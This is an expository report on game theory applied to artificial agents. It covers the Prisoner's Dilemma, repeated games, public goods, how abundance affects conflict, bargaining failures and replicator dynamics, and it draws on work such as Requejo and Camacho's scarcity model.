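# Cooperation and competition among artificial agents with and without resource limits

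## Agents, games and four kinds of limit

An artificial agent is a computer program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. When several agents with their own goals share an environment, they may help one another, compete for resources, or collude at the expense of outsiders. Economists, biologists and computer scientists analyse these outcomes with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The classic models usually assume some limit, such as food that runs out, a population that stops growing, or a player with only one body and one name. Some of these assumptions hold less well for software, since anyone with disk space can copy a program in seconds, and one program can trade under a hundred names. The question here is how far cooperation among agents depends on such limits, and on which ones.

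Programs already interact with real money at stake. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent in a very short time, and high-frequency trading programs played a major part. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, cite the crash as a disastrous interaction between algorithms and expect more such encounters as AI systems take over more decisions. They also point out that cooperation is not always welcome, because pricing programs that cooperate are colluding against the customer. This report therefore defines cooperation neutrally, as accepting a loss or forgoing a gain in a way that benefits the other agents involved, whatever happens to outsiders. Defection is taking the action that is better for oneself but worse for the others.

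### Three kinds of agent

An optimising agent is a program that picks or learns actions to raise a score, such as profit, points in a game or the number of messages delivered.

The simplest agents in this literature play fixed strategies, which a programmer writes in advance. Any optimising happens outside the program, when its author designs it or when a tournament eliminates low scorers. A reinforcement learner starts without a good rule. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that have earned high rewards. A language-model agent is a program that describes its situation in text to a large language model and carries out the action named in the reply. The prompt usually includes the agent's goal, but the replies may not raise the stated score, so experimenters have to measure whether they do.

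### One round

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game a hundred times in a row. The game later became known as the Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a second story with the same structure. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Suppose each values the cap they have at 1 and the other's cap at 2. Both decide at the same moment whether to hand theirs over (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Bill's payoff comes first in each cell.

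| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label these payoffs T for the temptation to defect alone (3), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (2), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other.

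If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 2 by handing over his and 3 by keeping it. If she keeps hers, he gets 0 by handing over his and 1 by keeping it. Keeping the cap is better by 1 in both cases, and the same holds for Rose. So both keep their caps and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by handing them over. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to make this choice, and doesn't have to guess what the other will do.

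Nash (1950) introduced the general concept of equilibrium in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players may randomise. In the cap game, a player who leaves mutual cooperation gains 1, and so does a lone cooperator who switches to defection. A player who leaves mutual defection loses 1. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium.

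None of this depends on selfishness, because the payoffs measure whatever the agents pursue. Their goals can even be almost identical. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality level from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's score is that quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, or 2 if they tie. At 7 and 7 both score 9, but an agent that drops to 6 scores 10. The other then does better by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues down to 0. The only equilibrium is 0 and 0, where each agent scores 2 and the service is worthless. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, typical learning algorithms that track only their own agent's score would end up there too.

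The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent has a reason to defect, yet all do better if all cooperate. Cooperation can fail for a different reason in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 4 to each, or either can catch a hare alone, worth 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who hunts the stag. Mutual hare-hunting is also an equilibrium, and hunting hare is safer because it guarantees 3, while hunting the stag is worth more on average only if the probability that the partner joins is more than 3/4.

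A pure coordination problem lacks even that tension. Two programs that do equally well with either of two file formats need only choose the same one, while two transmitters may need to choose different channels. One honest message, such as "I will use format A", is enough to coordinate them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate does not reduce the temptation to defect.

### Many rounds

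An agent that will meet the same partner again may lose future cooperation by defecting. In theory, this does not deter defection if both agents know which round is the last. They will defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The result changes when the end is uncertain. Let δ be the probability, after each round, that another one follows. Consider a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Against such a partner, an agent that always cooperates expects

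R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets T once. The partner never cooperates again, so the best it can do afterwards is P in every round, for a total of

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the payoffs above, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 1/2, cooperation and defection are both worth 4. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 20 and defection 12. At δ = 0.25, cooperation is worth 2.67 and defection 3.33.

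*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) gives the same bound as the condition under which two reinforcement learners can settle on grim trigger, with δ now standing for the weight a learner puts on the next round's reward. The paper also treats a delayed version that reacts only to the round before last. A defector then goes unpunished for two rounds instead of one, so the δ needed to sustain cooperation rises to the square root of the old threshold, about 0.71 for these payoffs.

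Cooperation becomes possible once δ reaches the threshold, but it is not guaranteed. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts, and folk theorems show that many outcomes in between are equilibria too. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled experimental data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. By their seventh repeated game, subjects opened with cooperation 49 per cent of the time where δ reached the threshold and 14 per cent where it did not. A stricter test is whether grim trigger is still the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect. In the cap game, this test raises the threshold for δ from 1/2 to 2/3. The cooperation rate was still only 56 per cent in the pooled games that passed it. Software agents may behave differently, but they face the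 same range of equilibria. Conitzer and Oesterheld call repetition a "rather brittle" solution because, in one model of players on a social network, a gradual change in the parameters made the largest group able to sustain cooperation drop abruptly from everybody to nobody.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested repeated play with fixed strategies at the start of the 1980s. He invited people to submit programs, 14 for a first tournament and 63 for a second, and had every program play every other. Tit for Tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defected first, answered defection at once and forgave quickly. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to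 run again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the replays. In a larger field of 272 strategies, however, no entry from Axelrod's tournament finished above 16th, and computer-trained strategies took most of the top places. The original field had an average cooperation rate of 75 per cent, which suited Tit for Tat because it does well among cooperators.

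### Public goods and common pools

Larger groups face social dilemmas too. A public good benefits everyone in a group whether or not they contributed to it, and one member's use leaves no less for the rest. Clean air and a bug fix in a free software library are examples. Experimenters study this problem with the public goods game. In a game with four agents, each might hold 10 units and be free to put them into a pot, which the organiser triples and divides equally among all four. If all contribute everything, each ends up with 30. If one contributes nothing, that agent ends up with 32.5 and the others with 22.5. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. Every unit contributed returns only three quarters of a unit to the contributor, so each agent does better by holding back, whatever the others do.

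A common-pool resource is a shared stock that is hard to fence off and shrinks with use, such as a fishery or a radio channel. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem of overuse famous in 1968 with the example of a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps all the income from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass. Economists call a good rival when one agent's use makes it unavailable to others, as with grass and fish but not the bug fix. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the gain from defecting in the public goods game is the same however many others cooperate, whereas on the pasture it grows as others hold back, because they leave more grass for the defector.

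### Four limits

Agents "without resource limits" may lack any of four limits, each of which affects a different part of the game. The supply of goods affects the payoffs. Computation and memory determine which strategies an agent can run. Limits on population growth determine whether one type of agent can spread only by displacing others. The number of copies and identities affects whether an agent's partners can recognise it when they meet again.

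A processor-hour on a shared cluster is a good in limited supply, because two agents that need the same hour cannot both have it. Abundance means a supply so large that one agent's use doesn't affect the others' use. Having more per head is a weaker condition. Adding 10 to all four payoffs of the cap game makes everyone richer, but the threshold is still (13 − 12)/(13 − 11) = 1/2, because it depends only on the differences between payoffs. People seem to respond in the same way. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared experiments with differently scaled payoffs and found no statistically significant effect of the amounts added to the payoffs or the factors multiplying them.

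Computation and memory limit an agent from the inside. Grim trigger needs two memory states, one for "no defection so far" and one for punishment. If a cloud provider charges for each state, two grim-trigger players never use the punishment state, so either can save money by deleting it. Deleting it removes the threat that sustained cooperation. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) shows that this happens at any positive price. The paper also shows that, when the price is low, programs can avoid the problem by opening with a few rounds of mutual defection and returning to them after any deviation, which keeps all their states in use.

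Population growth concerns how many agents can run at once. If a server holds exactly 1,000 agents and regularly replaces the lowest scorers with copies of the highest, one type can grow only as another shrinks. A host that starts new machines on demand lets both types grow, although their shares may still shift. Biologists describe such shifts with the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average.

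Copies and easily replaced identities have little counterpart among the people and animals for whom theorists built these models. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that software is routinely copied, so an agent may well play against a duplicate of itself. This can help cooperation. If two agents can read each other's code, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is in equilibrium with its copy, even in a single round. Easily replaced identities make cooperation harder. A trading program that cheats on an online marketplace and returns under a new account meets partners who have no record of the offence, so it escapes the punishment assumed in the threshold calculation. Contracts have the same problem if the party that signed can disappear.

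Energy and chips are physically finite, which limits processor-hours, working memory and the number of agents that can run at once. Copying a file takes almost no resources, and opening an account often takes only an email address. Storing another copy of an agent therefore uses very little, but running that copy requires its own share of a processor. Accounts stay easy to open only while the platform's operator allows it, since requiring a deposit or an identity check makes them scarce again.

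## Which conflicts disappear when supply is unlimited

Suppose n agents each want d units of a good. They can all have what they want if the supply is at least nd; otherwise, at least one goes short. Ten agents that each want 40 processor-hours a week need 400 in total, so they compete on a cluster that offers 300 hours but not on one that offers 400. Increasing the supply from 300 to 390 hours gives them more per head but still leaves them ten hours short in total. Hours beyond 400 make no difference because no agent has a use for them.

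This works only for agents with satiable goals, which a finite amount of resources can fully or almost fully satisfy. The supply must also be there when the agents need it. If all ten want processors on Monday morning, idle processors on Sunday don't help. An agent that doubts next week's supply also has a reason to reserve more than d now.

### Property rules amid plenty

In *Of Justice*, a section of the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the philosopher David Hume imagines a similar condition, in which nature is certain to give everyone whatever the greediest appetite could want. If somebody takes an object of mine, I can pick up another just as good, so there is no point in calling the first one mine. Hume thinks nobody would ever have invented rules of property under this condition, because they would be useless. As evidence, he notes that people leave air and water in common.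 But where water is scarce and land plentiful, people may own the water and leave the land in common.

In Hume's view, extreme want also suspends the rules of property. Survivors of a shipwreck grab whatever will keep them afloat, whoever owned it before. Property is useful between the two extremes, where goods are short but work and restraint can produce more of them. On this account, as supply grows from extreme want, the rules can become worth keeping and then pointless. Amid real abundance, an agent gives up nothing by leaving another's goods alone, so this restraint no longer counts as cooperation.

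Hume also saw that one thing can be plentiful while another that depends on it is scarce. Defenders of free navigation relied on the fact that ships can cross the sea without using it up, but they still had opponents because the profits of navigation were limited. Similarly, anyone can copy a pricing program, but two sellers with identical copies still compete for the same customers.

### Contributing to a public good

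Free-riding does not come from a shortage, so extra supply need not cure it. In a public goods game with n agents, an endowment of e units each and a multiplier r between 1 and n, each agent's payoff is

e + (r/n) · (total contributions) − own contribution.

Each additional unit an agent contributes changes its payoff by r/n − 1, which is negative because r is less than n. This change does not depend on the endowment e. With four agents (n = 4) and a tripled pot (r = 3), the agent loses a quarter of a unit for each unit it contributes, whether it started with 10 units or 10 million.

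An extra unit may matter less to a rich agent, however. A standard way to express this is logarithmic utility, where holding x units is worth ln x, so each doubling adds the same amount of utility. Suppose nobody else contributes. An agent with 10 units that gives one gets 0.75 back, which leaves it with 9.75 and lowers its utility by about 0.025. An agent with 1,000 units loses about 0.00025, a hundred times less, so a small fixed bonus could now be enough to make it contribute. Without a bonus, a strict maximiser still gives nothing, because giving leaves it with fewer units however many it starts with.

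Wealth can do more if private goods cannot replace the public good. Let an agent that contributes c have utility ln(e − c) + vG, where e is its wealth, G is the total contributed and v is the value of each unit contributed. Contributing the first unit lowers the agent's utility from private goods by about 1/e and adds v, so the agent gives nothing while e is below 1/v and gives e − 1/v above that. With v = 0.05, an agent with 10 units gives nothing, one with 100 gives 80, and one with 1,000 gives 980. The best joint plan for four such agents is to keep 5 units each, giving 95 out of 100 or 995 out of 1,000. The shortfall stays at 15 units per agent as their wealth grows, so it becomes a trivial share of that wealth.

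That result assumes that each extra unit of the public good is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that its value is also logarithmic, so that utility is ln(e − c) + ln G. Each agent then gives until the amount it keeps equals the total contributed, G. With four identical agents, e − c = 4c, so each gives a fifth of its endowment, although the joint optimum is to give half. Neither these fractions nor the utility lost by giving too little changes with e. Abundance therefore reduces free-riding only when private goods lose their value faster than the public good does.

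When wealth is unequal, poorer agents may contribute nothing even after everyone becomes richer. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the economics of voluntary contributions and derive a minimum income below which an agent gives nothing. In the logarithmic example, that minimum equals the size of the pot. If one agent has 100 units and three have 10 each, the rich one gives 50 and the others nothing. If all four endowments are ten times larger, the rich agent gives 500 and the others still give nothing, although each now has the 100 units that the rich one had before. Faias et al. also report a result by James Andreoni that, in large groups, only the richest contribute.

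Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses goods that many parties value on moral grounds, whoever pays for them, and calls the free-rider problem "surprisingly hard to escape". One remedy it discusses relies on agents that reason alike. If my decision to give is strong evidence that a similar agent will give too, then in the four-agent game with the tripled pot I can expect 1.5 units back for each unit I contribute, so giving looks worthwhile. This reasoning requires evidential decision theory, which counts what a choice indicates about other agents' choices as a reason for making it. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would still free-ride.

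### Goals that more supply cannot satisfy

A positional goal is a goal of doing better than others. If a firm ranks its trading programs by profit and keeps only the top one, doubling every program's profit does not change the ranking.

Partly positional goals make cooperation harder to sustain as well. Suppose each player in the cap game now subtracts a fraction α of the other's payoff from their own. The temptation payoff T stays at 3, the reward R falls from 2 to 2 − 2α and the punishment P falls from 1 to 1 − α. The threshold for grim trigger is then

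δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (1 + 2α)/(2 + α).

The threshold for cooperation rises from 1/2 at α = 0 to 0.8 at α = 0.5. At α = 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Adding 1,000 to everyone's original payoffs does not change the threshold for any α below 1. In larger groups, some agents can still help one another outrank the rest.

Hume considered envy a lesser danger to society because it works only "by intervals" and against particular people (*Treatise of Human Nature*, "Of the origin of justice and property"). Scoring agents by rank, however, makes the rivalry between them permanent.

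Hume worried far more about the desire for possessions, which he called "insatiable, perpetual, universal". This seems to conflict with the argument from abundance, which he repeats a few paragraphs later, since no supply can satisfy an insatiable desire. The two are consistent only if people can have enough of each particular good, as they do of air, while always wanting more of something else. Whether an artificial agent can have enough depends largely on how the designer writes its goal. The goal "Deliver these 500 messages" can be satisfied, or almost, because the agent might still use processor-hours to check that the messages had arrived. If the goal is "Deliver as many messages as possible", each agent's demand d has no finite value, so total demand nd exceeds the supply S however large S is.

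Insatiable agents can still make deals. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a race to colonise space in which every party burns resources to get ahead. This hurts even an agent that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips, because it could have made paperclips from the burnt resources. It and its rivals would all prefer a slower race, so they have a reason to agree on one.

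Carlsmith contrasts such agents with "locust-like" value systems, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Offering it a slower race would be pointless, because it wants the waste that the others want to avoid. Carlsmith's remedy is to stop anyone from creating locusts or to keep them from growing, but Carlsmith finds the control this would require frightening. How much damage locusts could do depends on whether defenders have the advantage in space. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum estimates the probability that they do at perhaps 80 per cent, and the expected loss from unrestrained locusts at about 20 per cent of the value at stake. These figures are guesses about distant technology, but the point about bargaining doesn't depend on them.

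### Harm as a side effect

Agents with plenty of everything they consume may still harm one another, a possibility that Hume's case of abundance excludes by assumption. Suppose two agents transmit on neighbouring radio channels, and each one's signal garbles some of the other's. Transmitting for *a* hours is worth 10*a* − *a*²/2 to the sender and does 4*a* units of harm to the neighbour. If electricity costs 6 an hour, each agent stops after 4 hours, when more time would be worth less than the electricity, and does 16 units of harm. If electricity is free, each transmits for 10 hours and does 40 units of harm.

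With free electricity, both agents run for 10 hours and end up with 50 − 40 = 10. If both stopped at 6 hours, each would get 42 − 24 = 18, but an agent that went back to 10 hours alone would get 26 and leave its neighbour with 2. Since 26 > 18 > 10 > 2, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the free electricity has increased the harm. The scarce good is now a clear channel. Abundance should cover that too, but it would then have to extend to everything the agents affect, which is much harder to provide than plenty of what they use.

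### When agents multiply

Abundance can also end because the number of agents grows. For the ten agents that each want 40 processor-hours a week, a cluster that supplies 400,000 hours a week is practically limitless, since it has room for 10,000 of them. If their number doubles every week, they fill it in ten weeks. A cluster a thousand times larger lasts about ten weeks more. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that human numbers tend to outgrow the food supply in this way, and the economist Robin Hanson has applied the argument to minds that run as software, which can multiply much faster than people. Growth in supply avoids the problem only if it keeps pace with the copying. Even a civilisation that expanded at the speed of light could not keep pace for ever, because the volume within its reach would grow with the cube of time, which repeated doubling eventually overtakes.

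The argument depends on agents having a reason to copy themselves. An agent that wants only 40 hours of processor time for its own task gains nothing from a second agent that wants another 40. In a mixed population, though, a single type that copies itself can fill the cluster. Running costs slow its growth, since each copy needs its own processor time. But an owner who makes copies for profit will keep going until the last one earns only what it costs to run, and by then the spare capacity is gone.

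Crowding need not make the copies compete with one another. If they share the goal of getting certain messages delivered, they don't care which of them does it and can divide the processors accordingly. They do compete if each copy's goal refers to itself, for example to its own score. In either case, they may crowd out agents with other goals. A more direct response to crowding is to limit copying, and Carlsmith lists enforced limits on reproduction among the ways of restraining locusts. Such a limit can keep total demand nd below supply S indefinitely, but the goods then stay abundant only because someone restricts the number of copies.

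### Why agents fight over goods they could divide

Scarcity gives agents something to disagree about but does not explain why they would fight over it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two parties who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if party A wins with probability p, and fighting costs A and B fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. This assumes that neither party likes gambling for its own sake.

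Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, ask the same question about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that match or exceed humans across most tasks. They call a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for every agent involved. They argue that AGIs might fail to avoid such conflicts, and that some might not regard conflict as costly. Locusts that enjoy the waste would be an example of the latter.

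Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties fail to reach a deal. One is that they have private information and a motive to lie about it. If both parties are sure they would win, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Telling each other the truth would solve this, but a weak party also gains by claiming to be strong, so the claim isn't credible. Proving strength may also reduce a party's chance of winning. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing the plans on which its chances depended.

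The other reason is that the parties cannot bind themselves to keep a deal. Suppose whoever attacks first in the $100 example wins with probability 3/4. A surprise attack is then worth $75 − $20 = $55 to either side. Each side would need at least $55 not to attack, and there is only $100 to divide. Both would still prefer an even split to a fight if someone could enforce it. Repetition helps in the cap game but not here, because the victim of a successful first strike may not survive to retaliate.

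A shift in power has a similar effect. Suppose the parties divide $100 in every period and value each period at 0.9 of the one before, so the whole stream is worth $1,000. One party has an even chance of winning a fight now but only a 10 per cent chance from the next period on. Fighting now is worth 500 − 20 = $480 to it, where $20 is the cost of fighting. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the full $100 now. After that, the rival has no reason to leave it more than a fight would then be worth, which is 100 − 20 = $80, or $72 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most $172, so it attacks.

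In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces first-strike and preventive wars to large, rapid shifts in power. He argues that disputes over indivisible goods, such as a throne, are also commitment problems, because the parties could draw lots but the loser might fight anyway. Copying can settle such a dispute when two agents want the same file, but not when they want the same web address.

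More goods can change how much agents stand to gain by fighting, but they do not in themselves reveal anyone's strength or make promises binding. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that if technology gave humanity a thousand times its present resources, cooperating would be a safer way to become better off than fighting over them. Whether this holds depends on the size of the gain and how the agents value it. Suppose two agents have 1 unit each and can get 1,000 each by sharing a new technology. If they fight over it, the winner gets 2,000 and the loser stays at 1. With logarithmic utility, fighting is the better choice only for an agent with more than a 91 per cent chance of winning. If the technology multiplied their resources by only ten, the figure would be 77 per cent. For an agent that values every unit equally, anything above an even chance is enough in both cases.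 An article with the same title adds that the parties must understand these prospects in advance.

Agents that value every unit equally may even become more likely to fight. If Fearon's prize rises from $100 to $100,000 while fighting still costs each side $20, the range of splits that both prefer to fighting shrinks from 40 per cent of the prize to 0.04 per cent, and a tiny first-strike advantage is enough to eliminate it. In Powell's model, the size of the prize makes no difference because fighting destroys a fixed fraction of it. How agents reach abundance also matters. If one agent gets its new processors a year before its rival does, the rival faces the falling odds of the preventive-war example.

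Software agents may have remedies of their own, such as showing each other their code. Most research on agents with readable code has examined how they can commit to a deal. Di Giovanni and Clifton note in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that this research has neglected private information. An agent that shares its code must also convince the other side that it actually runs that code. Contracts can let agents commit where someone enforces them. None of these remedies depends on how plentiful the disputed goods are.

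| Source of conflict | Effect of abundant goods | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable agents want the same good | Removed | nd stays at or below S |
| Free-riding, payoffs counted in units | Unchanged | r is less than n |
| Free-riding, extra units worth less to the rich | Weakened or unchanged | Weakened if private goods lose value faster than the public good |
| Positional goals | Unchanged | Rank is all that counts |
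| Insatiable goals, each extra unit worth less | Weakened | A defeated agent loses far more than a winner gains |
| Insatiable goals, each unit worth the same | Unchanged | A larger prize can make fighting more likely if its cost is fixed |
| Locust-like goals | Unchanged | The agent values the waste itself |
| Harm as a side effect | Unchanged | Harm grows if free inputs increase the harmful activity |
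| Agents that multiply | Removed for a time | Lasts until nd reaches S |
| Private information | Weakened or unchanged | Weakened if winning matters less |
| Inability to commit | Weakened or unchanged | Weakened if winning matters less; uneven growth can make it worse |

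## Selection when growth is limited and when it is not

When agents copy themselves at different rates, the make-up of a population changes even if no agent changes its behaviour. Cooperators usually copy themselves more slowly than defectors because they give others resources that defectors keep. Their share of the population can fall just as fast without a population cap as with one, although only under a cap must one type shrink for another to grow. Some other limits on growth slow defectors more than cooperators.

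### From exponential growth to shares

Let a population contain C cooperators growing at rate r_C and D defectors growing at rate r_D, so that

dC/dt = r_C C and dD/dt = r_D D.

The cooperators' share is x = C/(C + D). By the quotient rule, it changes at the rate

dx/dt = [r_C C(C + D) − C(r_C C + r_D D)]/(C + D)² = (r_C − r_D) · CD/(C + D)².

Since C/(C + D) is x and D/(C + D) is 1 − x, this simplifies to

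dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r_C − r_D).

The average growth rate is r̄ = x r_C + (1 − x) r_D, so r_C − r̄ equals (1 − x)(r_C − r_D). Substituting gives the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(r_C − r̄).

*Ecological theatre and the evolutionary game* derives the equation for any number of types in the same way, starting from unlimited exponential growth and never imposing a cap. With two types, adding the same death rate to both would not affect their shares, because only the difference between their growth rates matters.

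### How a cap turns slower growth into elimination

Suppose defectors grow exponentially at rate r and cooperators at r − c, where c is the amount by which cooperating reduces their growth rate. The ratio of cooperators to defectors at time t is then its starting value times e^(−ct). The difference in growth rates is still c if the cooperators' help raises everyone's growth rate equally, or if a host holds the population at a fixed size by deleting agents at random, since this lowers both rates by the same amount.

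Let r be 0.5 a week and c be 0.1, and start with 500 agents of each type.

| | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| After 10 weeks, no cap | 27,299 | 74,207 | 27% |
| After 10 weeks, cap of 1,000 | 269 | 731 | 27% |

Cooperators make up the same share of the population in both cases, but their number has grown 55-fold without the cap and nearly halved with it. After about 69 weeks, their share falls to one in a thousand. On the capped host that is a single agent, which random deletion will soon remove. Without the cap there would be nearly 500 trillion cooperators. No real host could run that many, so some cap would take effect long before then, and cooperators would then be eliminated because they grow more slowly.

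Even when total growth is not limited, the number of cooperators may stop growing. In the cap game between Bill and Rose, suppose each agent's growth rate equals its average payoff against a random partner, and let x be the share of agents who cooperate. Cooperators then grow at a rate of 2x and defectors at 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x. Defectors always grow faster by 1, so x falls toward 0, and cooperators grow only by meeting other cooperators. If the two groups start equal in number, the number of cooperators rises fourfold and then levels off. Even a small death rate would then wipe them out. To keep growing, cooperators need a source of growth that remains when nearly everyone around them defects.

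A cap eliminates the slower type only if the host keeps replacing agents. Suppose nobody deletes agents and both types copy themselves more slowly as free space runs out. A host with 1,000 places that starts with 50 agents of each type ends up with about 376 cooperators and 624 defectors, and the mix then stops changing.

The two types must also compete for the same places. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* starts from the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which each type has its own growth rate and each pair of types has its own crowding effect. Suppose each of our two types would fill 1,000 places if it were alone, and is crowded half as much by an agent of the other type as by one of its own. Both types then settle at about 667. Their different growth rates affect how quickly they reach that number, but not the number itself.

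A slower type's share also does not always fall towards zero when growth is unlimited. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* examines types that grow more slowly than exponentially and finds that all of them keep a share. If each type's growth is proportional to the square root of its number, with coefficients of 0.5 for defectors and 0.4 for cooperators, the cooperators' share settles at 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.5²), or 39 per cent.

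### A model in which scarcity protects cooperators

*Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) describes a population in which cooperators survive only when resources are scarce. Each agent stores either one unit of a resource or none. All agents receive new units at the same average rate, and an agent that gets a second unit splits into two copies with one unit each. Cooperators and defectors differ only in that defectors steal. The agents have no memory, cannot recognise one another and meet at random.

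Three quantities describe the model:

- α is the attack rate, the number of attacks per unit of time by a defector that holds a unit. A defector without one cannot attack.
- γ is the supply per head, the number of units each agent receives per unit of time.
- q is the expected attack cost, the probability that an attacker loses its own unit in an attack, whether or not it steals anything.

If every agent holds a unit, a cooperator that is attacked loses 1 and its attacker gains 1 − q on average, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But a victim may have nothing to steal, so the payoffs depend on how many agents hold a unit.

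Let C₁ and C₀ be the shares of the population made up of cooperators with and without a unit, and D₁ and D₀ the same for defectors. Every agent dies at the same rate f. Requejo and Camacho's equations are then, slightly rearranged,

dC₀/dt = αC₁D₁ − γC₀ − fC₀

dC₁/dt = −αC₁D₁ + γ(C₀ + C₁) − fC₁

dD₁/dt = α(C₁ − q)D₁ + γ(D₀ + D₁) − fD₁

f = (C₁ + D₁)[γ + α(1 − q)D₁].

In the first equation, theft empties cooperators, new supply refills them, and death removes them. The second equation has the same theft term with the opposite sign. A delivery adds one full cooperator whether it fills an empty agent or splits a full one. In the third equation, attacks increase the number of armed defectors (those holding a unit) only if the chance of finding a full cooperator exceeds the attack cost q. Stealing from other defectors only moves units between defectors. The last equation keeps the population constant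 by setting the death rate equal to the rate at which agents split. D₀ is the remainder of the total.

Dividing by γ leaves only q and β = α/γ, the number of attacks an armed defector makes in the average time between two deliveries to the same agent. A high β means scarce supply or frequent attacks, and the two have the same effect on the mix. Below a threshold β_c, the cooperators die out. Above it, the population settles into a stable mixture whatever the starting proportions. The threshold is approximately

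β_c ≈ q^(−3).

For q = 0.5 this gives 8, close to the 7.58 that Requejo and Camacho found numerically. At half the supply that corresponds to the threshold, cooperators make up about 26 per cent of the population. Their share does not exceed about 53 per cent even as supply approaches zero.

Cooperators never take over entirely when q is below 1. In a population of full cooperators, a single armed defector always finds something to steal and gains 1 − q per attack, so its type spreads. As defectors multiply, they empty the cooperators' stores and each theft yields less, until the two types reproduce at the same rate. This explains why a mixture can be stable, but not why it requires scarcity. In the mixture, the average amount stolen per attack on a cooperator depends only on q, not on supply.

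Requejo and Camacho attribute the effect of scarcity to a drop in the number of defectors able to attack. When units arrive rarely, few agents of either type hold one. Defectors also rob one another and lose units in failed attacks, which leaves still more of them unable to attack. Solving the equations for a population of defectors with q = 0.5 shows how this helps a rare cooperator. The growth rates in the table are per unit of supply that an agent receives, before deaths.

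| β | Defectors that are armed | Growth rate of defectors | Growth rate of a rare cooperator type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 7.58 | 24% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Scarcity hurts defectors more than cooperators. Every attack uses some of a defector's supply, and most victims are now empty, so defectors waste much of what they have. Cooperators lose only what armed defectors take, and that loss levels off because so few defectors are armed. This protection depends on defectors not knowing which agents hold a unit. A defector that could see this would avoid most of the waste.

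In this model, abundance means only a larger supply per agent. The population stays the same size however high γ is, because agents die as fast as they split. This cap on population size is not what protects the cooperators, because the population shares would follow the same equations if no agents died and the supply per agent stayed the same. In that case, f would be the population's growth rate.

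Requejo and Camacho cite experiments with yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* in which cooperative strains survived at low glucose concentrations, even in unstructured populations. This result agrees with the model, although other mechanisms could also produce it.

### When supply changes only the number of agents

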